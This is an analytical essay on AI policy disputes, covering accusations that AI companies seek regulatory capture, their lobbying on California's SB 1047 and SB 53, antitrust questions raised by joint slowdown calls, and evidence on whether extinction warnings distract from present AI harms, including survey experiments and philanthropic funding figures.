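Andreessen named no companies, but David Sacks did. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI from the start of the administration until March 2026. In October 2025 he responded to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. (His phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" refers to donors and charities, and is a separate accusation.)

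Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance.

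The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts and Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied on X that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He noted that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies whose revenue or training spending was below a set level, or covered only the most capable models. Sacks then wrote that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

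Baker offered the closest thing to direct evidence of a motive. He said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not addressed it. The claim is hearsay from unnamed people, and even an accurate quotation would show only that Amodei expected Anthropic to win, not that he planned to win through regulation.

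Sacks used the words "regulatory capture" again for the legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

### The opposite complaint from the left

Critics on the left also think the companies exploit talk of danger, but accuse them of resisting rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks by AI. The companies wanted governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI through trusted providers, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

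The consumer group Public Citizen attacked the letter in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*. Its director of federal AI policy, JB Branch, wrote that companies with systems that had already broken into other firms were asking for help while paying lobbyists "to weaken or block the very guardrails that could make our world safer". He argued that if the threat justified urgent action by government, it also justified binding rules for the companies. Several of the signatories also have an obvious commercial interest unrelated to shutting out startups, because they sell AI models or security software that a frightened hospital might buy with public money.

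Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, took a slightly different line when AI executives called for a slowdown that September. Its director, Evan Greer, wrote in the group's *Statement* (2026) that nobody should trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should believe them about the danger. She wanted strict regulation that did not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. Two days later Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation and warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

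These critics take the risks seriously, even though they think the companies are cynical. In November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company to stop them developing advanced systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

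An older version of the complaint is that warning about AI's dangers is a form of advertising. When the heads of the AI companies signed the CAIS statement in 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't intend to have. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes both. Saying that AI might end the world implies that it is powerful, which may impress some investors. But such warnings may also hurt the companies. Gavin Baker, an investor, complained in 2026 that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding the opposition to data centres.

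Andreessen's charge, from industry, implies that large AI companies would lobby for strict, binding rules, whereas Public Citizen's, from the left, implies that they would warn about the danger in general terms and then oppose the bills.

### Do strict rules cost small firms more?

The usual argument is that a safety plan or an audit costs about the same whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied this to proposals for certifying AI models, arguing that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers, security teams and government contacts, which a startup or an open-source project would have to find.

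Studies of other industries support this only in part. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic (2023), estimated the share of their wage bills that American firms spent on complying with regulation between 2002 and 2014. The share peaked in workplaces with around 500 employees. This suggests that a badly designed AI rule would do less harm to tiny start-ups than to companies big enough to challenge the leaders but not yet big enough to absorb the cost.

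The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, provides better evidence on market structure. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, sites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

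That law applied to firms of every size. Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small firms, and in AI they have generally tried to. Kahn also argued that a burden on small firms isn't necessarily a reason to reject a rule. Large restaurant chains find it easier to comply with food safety rules than family restaurants do, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would abolish the rules to get more. The comparison somewhat understates the risk to competition in AI, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, and losing one competitor does more harm in a market of five than in a market of 3,000. But the price of computing power keeps far more companies away from the frontier than any safety law has.

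### Gaining from a rule and arranging it

Large firms often do well out of rules that they opposed. Google and other American technology companies lobbied to weaken the European privacy law, and Google then gained from it. Andreessen's own example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that big banks had hijacked it, because the banks that were too big to fail in 2008 later became much larger. In 2015 Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, told investors that regulation and technology had raised the barriers to entering his industry to a historic high, which supports Andreessen on who gained. But the big banks had fought many of the act's main provisions, and some of them grew because the government encouraged them to buy failing rivals during the crisis, before the act existed.

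Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent, so a critic has to show what the companies did as well as who would gain. Lobbying on particular bills is the best evidence available, because a company that wants a barrier has to support it while legislators are deciding whether to adopt it.

### What the companies did in California

Two California bills written by state senator Scott Wiener are good tests of this charge. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 became law in 2025.

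| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plans, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down; the state could sue over catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
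| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No endorsement; wanted compliance with federal or European schemes to count instead |
| Google | Opposed | No endorsement |
| Meta | Opposed | No endorsement beforehand; afterwards called it a positive step |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical |

SB 1047 was the stricter bill, so a company seeking a barrier should have wanted it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and that Congress, not the states, should deal with such risks. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a new state agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Wiener made many of the changes, and Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm approval. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies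 signed a letter supporting the bill, so in several cases staff disagreed with their company.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which left out small developers. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Some opponents had a more serious worry, that the developer of an openly released model might be liable for what other people did after modifying it. Amendments reduced this risk, but a developer considering releasing a very capable model openly would still have had reason to hesitate.

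The lobbying over SB 1047 fits Public Citizen's account much better than Andreessen's. It was not an isolated case. Three weeks after Sam Altman signed the CAIS statement, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. In May 2023 Altman had told a Senate committee that the most capable models should need a government licence. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". A company with a long-term plan to use licences for protection would hardly have changed its mind about them. Chalfant (2026) noted in *Debatable* that several firms also spend money on elections to influence AI rules.

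Sacks had a stronger case against Anthropic than against other large AI developers, because it was the first of them to endorse SB 53. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Even a16z's head of government affairs acknowledged that the law made some allowance for startups, though he thought it could still entrench the biggest companies. Anthropic, whose revenue was already in the billions, was endorsing obligations that would apply to it but not to most of the startups Sacks was defending.

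Anthropic still gave up little by endorsing SB 53, because it already published a safety framework. The law required its rivals to keep publishing theirs, so Anthropic had less reason to fear that they would stop to save time. That is a real competitive benefit, but it disadvantages OpenAI, Google and Meta. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised Amodei for proposing too little. He had described a possible catastrophe for civilisation and then recommended starting with transparency laws such as SB 53, which the article described as belonging to "a different world". If Anthropic had been exaggerating the danger to get strict rules, it would presumably have asked for them.

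### Signatures and wording

Many senior executives have signed the letters, as Andreessen's argument predicts. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the CAIS statement, and Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. But the CAIS statement contains no proposal, so signing it committed nobody to anything. CAIS's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lost most of these allies when it sponsored SB 1047 alongside Encode. Altman had signed the CAIS statement in 2023, but a year later his company tried to stop the bill.

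Altman's remark in July 2026 that OpenAI helped to shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier* is stronger evidence of company influence. Axios reported the remark, along with his statement that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials. Readers had good reason to take the letter as the view of more than a thousand employees, and most readers won't have known that an employer had influenced the text.

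OpenAI's changes to the letter's wording are not public. The letter requests tools to pace AI, but it does not propose licences, a minimum size for developers or restrictions on open models, so startups would have no reason to object to the request. If OpenAI's involvement had an effect, it probably made the text vaguer. Vaguer text would help a company that wanted credit for concern without an obligation to act, as Public Citizen alleges, more than one that wanted to keep competitors out of its market.

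The companies also disagree about what they want. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the last week of July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in favour of open models. Three days later, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales and on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, because both were helping Chinese firms build powerful models that anyone can download. He did not ask for a ban on such models.

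Anthropic's safety policy and its commercial interest align most closely on these controls. Free Chinese models compete directly with Anthropic's paid models, and distillation lets a rival copy some of what Anthropic spent money to develop. The controls may still be justified, since a model that nobody can withdraw is harder to make safe. But they are Anthropic's own proposals, and none of the main open letters on AI includes them.

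### Musk and the pause letter

Musk is a harder case because he stood to gain from the letter he signed. The Nevada company that became xAI dates from 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on FLI's pause letter. Musk didn't announce xAI until July. When he called on every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, the public did not know he was starting a competitor to OpenAI, which he had co-founded and then left on bad terms. His foundation was also a major donor to FLI.

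The letter immediately drew suspicion that Musk wanted to slow down the competition. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, called this idea "quite hilarious" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that "this is not about one company". FLI's account of the drafting is consistent with his, but Tegmark's answer doesn't explain why Musk signed, which he couldn't know for certain.

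A pause would have suited xAI very well. It had no model in March 2023, and the one it released that November was weaker than GPT-4. A six-month ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while allowing xAI to hire staff, buy chips and train its first system. This is the reverse of what Andreessen described, because a cap on the most advanced models helps newcomers catch up with the leader.

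On the other hand, Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, and had first given money to FLI eight years before the letter. He also supported SB 1047 in August 2024, when xAI was building one of the world's largest AI computing centres and would have had to comply. That is hard to explain as an attempt to handicap others, though by then he was suing OpenAI and may have enjoyed taking the opposite side. He most likely believed the warning and also saw the advantage. His case is a good argument for asking the signatories of such letters to disclose their financial interests, which FLI did not do on its public list. It doesn't show that FLI was working for xAI, and the content of the letter would have been the same without him.

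### The slowdown calls of autumn 2026

Until 2026 the premise that large AI companies want strict rules was weak for all of them except, arguably, Anthropic. It became stronger that autumn. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to *AI leaders beg*. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that Congress adopt mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous training runs. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, observed that Anthropic had already adopted some of the rules voluntarily and that the proposals had been received coolly elsewhere.

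These binding rules would burden Anthropic, but whether they would protect it from competitors depends on the details. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and both must wait 90 days between models. Its lead stays the same, and any developer too far behind for the rule to apply gains on both. The wait therefore does little to keep newcomers out. The power to block training carries more risk of shielding Anthropic, and Sacks's comparison with the DMV is most convincing here. Even without corruption, an official who knows Anthropic's staff and has read its safety reports for years may approve its plans quickly and hesitate over those of an unfamiliar company.

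He had already objected to the September proposals. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes his advice that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He wrote that the companies should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, under which people can sue over harm from a defective product. This last worry has some merit, because a company whose model has government approval can cite that approval in court when the model causes harm.

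But Sacks's advice carried legal risk. Five days after Constantin's article appeared, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers alleged the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. They argue that customers pay for models that improve, and get less for their money if rivals agree to improve them more slowly.

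American antitrust law treats competitors' joint requests to the government very differently from private deals between them. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, and the firm disguised the campaign as the work of independent citizens' groups. The Supreme Court disapproved of the deception but held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to lobby together, even if they aim to damage a rival. Executives who jointly ask Congress to slow their whole industry are therefore fairly safe from antitrust liability, even if they act out of self-interest.

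A private agreement to slow down has no such protection, even if it is well intentioned. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a profession could not overrule it. A court might respond the same way to AI companies that agreed to delay their models. The subscribers will still have to prove that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it isn't enough that several companies acted alike, and four executives could praise the same essay without having agreed to anything.

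Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety together, but Altman did not think that safety work needed to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued such guidance in 2014, when they said that companies could normally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. They needed no new statute to do so. Similar guidance could let AI companies tell one another how a model escaped from a test, but it would be much harder to extend to an agreement about when to train the next model.

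## The charge that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

While Public Citizen objects to how companies use warnings about AI, many AI ethics researchers object to the warnings themselves, because they think talk of extinction takes attention, money and legislation away from people AI already harms. They made this charge within days of the pause letter of March 2023, and some were especially annoyed that FLI had cited their work in it.

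### The Stochastic Parrots authors

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They warned about the energy these models use, the prejudices the models absorb from internet text, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's work on AI ethics. Google objected to the paper, and both had left on bad terms before it was published.

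FLI cited the paper in the first footnote of the pause letter as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. The paper was about the models of the day, which were not thought to have such intelligence. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher FLI had cited, said that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as climate change. She complained that risks short of extinction did not get "Hollywood-level attention", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

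The four authors published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on 31 March (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected first to FLI's language, arguing that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" lead people to trust chatbots too much and to think of the AI system as the one that acts. But a company chose to build the system, trained it on other people's work and put it on sale. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

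They also criticised FLI for treating AI's direction as settled and only its speed as open when it asked for time for society to adapt. They argued that the race to build larger models is a series of business decisions, which the law can change. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make synthetic media recognisable, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output, artists whose work companies had taken, and immigrants facing automated border controls.

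The authors went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. In it, FLI asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda and whether to automate away all jobs, and called for watermarks on synthetic material, a proposal the authors supported. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis granted that the letter correctly identified job losses and misinformation as risks. But FLI didn't mention exploited workers or the taking of artists' work. The authors' complaint that fear overshadowed the useful proposals is also fairly convincing, since the demand for a pause got far more attention than the rest of the letter.

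### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind the field

Gebru now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper in which she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence comes from a set of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to enhance human beings. Gebru and Torres connect these movements to the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America, and argue that its prejudices survive among people who now speak of "safety" and of benefiting humanity. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, because engineers cannot test a system for safety if nobody has specified what it is for.

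If the future could hold a trillion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, more than almost anyone could save today by other means. According to a Time profile of Gebru, she and Torres argue that people who reason this way will tolerate great inequality and poverty if it makes a good outcome slightly more likely.

Some people in AI safety do reason this way, but people can worry about extinction without valuing the distant future. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average. The teachers' union and the evangelical leaders who endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence in 2026 are not transhumanists.

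Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether the label tells us anything. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, pointed out that even critics of these movements are unsure how many AI developers hold such beliefs, and that a field with objectionable origins can still produce valuable work. The theory may describe some of the field's founders and donors quite well, but it concerns why they took an interest in the danger, which could be real even if their reasons were bad.

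### Did safety work help the industry?

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued that fears of extinction had "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" since 2023, and that officials had therefore neglected both new rules and the enforcement of existing law. It also argued that philanthropists' and governments' interest in extreme risks had tied governments more closely to the industry. Most of the resulting work was voluntary. The American and British safety institutes worked with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI on how to test models, and so came to rely on the industry's expertise.

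The safety institutes had to rely on the companies' cooperation because no American law obliged a company to let the government test an unreleased model. AI Now fairly treats the companies' opposition to California's SB 1047 as proof that their promises were empty. But safety organisations had sponsored that bill, which would have made audits compulsory, so they were clearly not content with voluntary cooperation.

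Gebru made a related argument in an October 2026 interview, saying that AI companies were engaged in "a ploy for regulatory capture" instead of facing liability under existing laws (Goodman 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*).

Tim Scott (2026) applied the criticism to open letters in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Scott compared *Pacing the Frontier* with the letter in favour of open models that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had published four days earlier. More than 270 companies and organisations signed the open-models letter within two weeks. Although the two letters seem to contradict each other, Scott thought they led to a "two-tier arrangement". Companies would embed open models throughout the economy, while a few frontier developers helped to define the dangers of the most advanced systems and write the rules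 for them. Neither letter discusses whether private companies should have this much power, but FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration has a section on the concentration of power.

By the autumn of 2026, writers on the left disagreed about the danger itself. On 14 September, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The same day, in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* took a position between the two, arguing that nobody needs to settle the question of extinction to see that private companies should not have such power over the future.

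In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball went further than Lennard and called extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. This does not fit the dates, because Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute was already working on the risk in 2005, ten years before OpenAI existed.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) suggested another way the warnings might do harm. If people exaggerate what AI can do, armies and hospitals may use it before it is ready. This could happen even if the warnings drew no attention from present harms.

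### Public attention

"Distraction" can refer to public concern, charitable money or government action, and a change in one need not affect the others. Only the effect on public concern has had a proper experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

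The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

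The headlines about extinction raised concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The charge of distraction depends on how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms, which the table shows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
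|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so they could expect a few p-values to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and they adjusted for this. After adjustment, the only clear effect in the table is an increase in concern about immediate harms.

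The second study's result for impact deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. Participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third study the effect was slightly positive, and judging by the published figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. The third study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked everyone to rate all the statements instead of one of each kind. Still, the two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be small even if real.

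Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. In a University of Zurich press release, Emma Hoes concluded, with suitable caution, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Extinction warnings may also be too weak to crowd out other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for AI Now rose in the months after the letters of spring 2023, which is consistent with the warnings not crowding out other worries, though ChatGPT was increasing interest in almost everything to do with AI.

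#### What the experiments leave open

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read five headlines in one sitting, so the results can't show the effect of years of coverage. The experiments also compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, so they don't test what happens when one story replaces another. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a biased hiring program, and readers could then be less concerned about bias than if they had read the dropped story, even if the extinction story doesn't itself reduce their concern.

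A survey respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a legislative committee chair with one free afternoon for a hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open how institutions set their agendas and spend their money.

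### Money

AI safety now receives much more philanthropic money than work on present harms. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $540 million in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting. The largest comparable effort on present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. It pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Some of that will go to education and the arts.

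The difference is just as obvious between individual organisations. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the coalition's first pooled grants, from May 2026. Twelve organisations shared $8 million, and AI Now and DAIR got $500,000 each. AI Now was also due $2 million directly from MacArthur, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The safety research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

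The imbalance is real, but it doesn't show that one field took money from the other. In November 2023, after a year of headlines about extinction, the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* announced that ten foundations were already investing more than $200 million in public interest work on AI. It gave no period for that sum, so we can't calculate a growth rate, but these funders were not leaving the field. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, meanwhile, got involved in AI because they were worried about catastrophe, and would probably not have paid for research on biased algorithms otherwise. If AI safety grants displaced anything at Coefficient Giving, it was more likely work on malaria vaccines or farm animal welfare, which share its budget.

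A little money has moved between the two fields. The Packard Foundation is a member of Humanity AI, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for meetings of scientists about AI risk. The foundation took $150,000 of this from a programme for just societies, democracy and rights, which is about the closest thing to displacement in the grant records. In the other direction, Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million in 2026 for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries (Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026)).

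Grant records cannot show what a donor would have done without extinction warnings, and they do not track where people choose to work. Critics quoted by Bristow and colleagues think safety groups have been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential jobs. A talented graduate who joins a safety group is not studying discrimination, but nobody has counted how many would otherwise have done so.

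### Laws and agencies

The best evidence that extinction warnings drew government attention from present harms comes from Britain. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with effects on society. The government explained that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. In a speech in London during the summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, called for action on threats "currently causing harm" as well.

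In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. This closely matches AI Now's description of a public body that drops a present harm to concentrate on severe risks while its government moves closer to a company. The timing suggests that Britain also wanted the goodwill of the Trump administration, which had just taken office and was hostile to both AI regulation and work on bias.

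Legislation gives the charge much less support. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. AI Now itself called the order a bright spot. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that stressing hypothetical harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", but she found the order "quite comprehensive". The EU's AI Act has rules for the most powerful models, but it also bans social scoring and sets strict requirements for AI used in hiring and credit.

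California's legislators debated bills on extreme risks and on present harms at the same time, and attention to extreme risks doesn't seem to have held back the other bills. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. In autumn 2025 he signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other.

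Congress has passed very little on either extinction risk or the present harms of AI. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It has passed no comparable law on extinction that could have taken the place of one on discrimination. Industry lobbying and the Trump administration's opposition to regulation explain the lack of federal rules better than a shortage of attention does, and they have hindered both camps.

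A committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe (described in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*).

AI Now's complaint about weak enforcement of existing law could be correct even though legislators kept passing laws on present harms. Statute books do not show which bills nobody drafted, which investigations an agency put off, or what an adviser left out of a minister's briefing. Testing the complaint would require figures on the agencies' staffing and caseloads before and after 2023, which AI Now did not provide.

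### Shared causes and the underlying disagreement

Many people who sign letters about extreme risks also care about present harms. Signatories of the pause letter told MIT students who interviewed them that their reasons included misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that people should normally assume claims of distraction are false, though he accepted that one worry does sometimes displace another. Worries can reinforce each other when they call for the same remedy. For example, a rule that makes companies disclose how they trained a model helps both people looking for stolen artwork and people looking for dangerous capabilities.

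Bristow and colleagues list several letters on which the two camps worked together. The camps asked the EU to include general-purpose models in the AI Act, called for restrictions on deepfakes made without consent, and sought legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. Buolamwini signed the deepfake letter in 2024, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of the famous 2023 letters. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker described talk of extinction as a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention, but in March 2026 she signed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes the prohibition on superintelligence. She may still hold her earlier view, since the declaration also covers liberty and corporate power, but she no longer thought it a reason not to sign.

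The camps still disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Bristow and colleagues think this disagreement underlies many of the camps' other disputes, including the one over resources. People who consider the danger imaginary will see any time spent on it as wasted, even if that time would not have gone to something better. Those who consider it real will see it as one more problem to address, not as a distraction from other problems.

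Huw Price, Tallinn's co-founder at Cambridge, made a version of this argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a Nature editorial that asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A critic who wants the subject dropped must therefore show that extinction is extremely improbable, and pointing to present harms doesn't do that. Price's principle justifies taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't settle how much money and legislative time the risk should get, which is what Gebru and AI Now are mostly arguing about.

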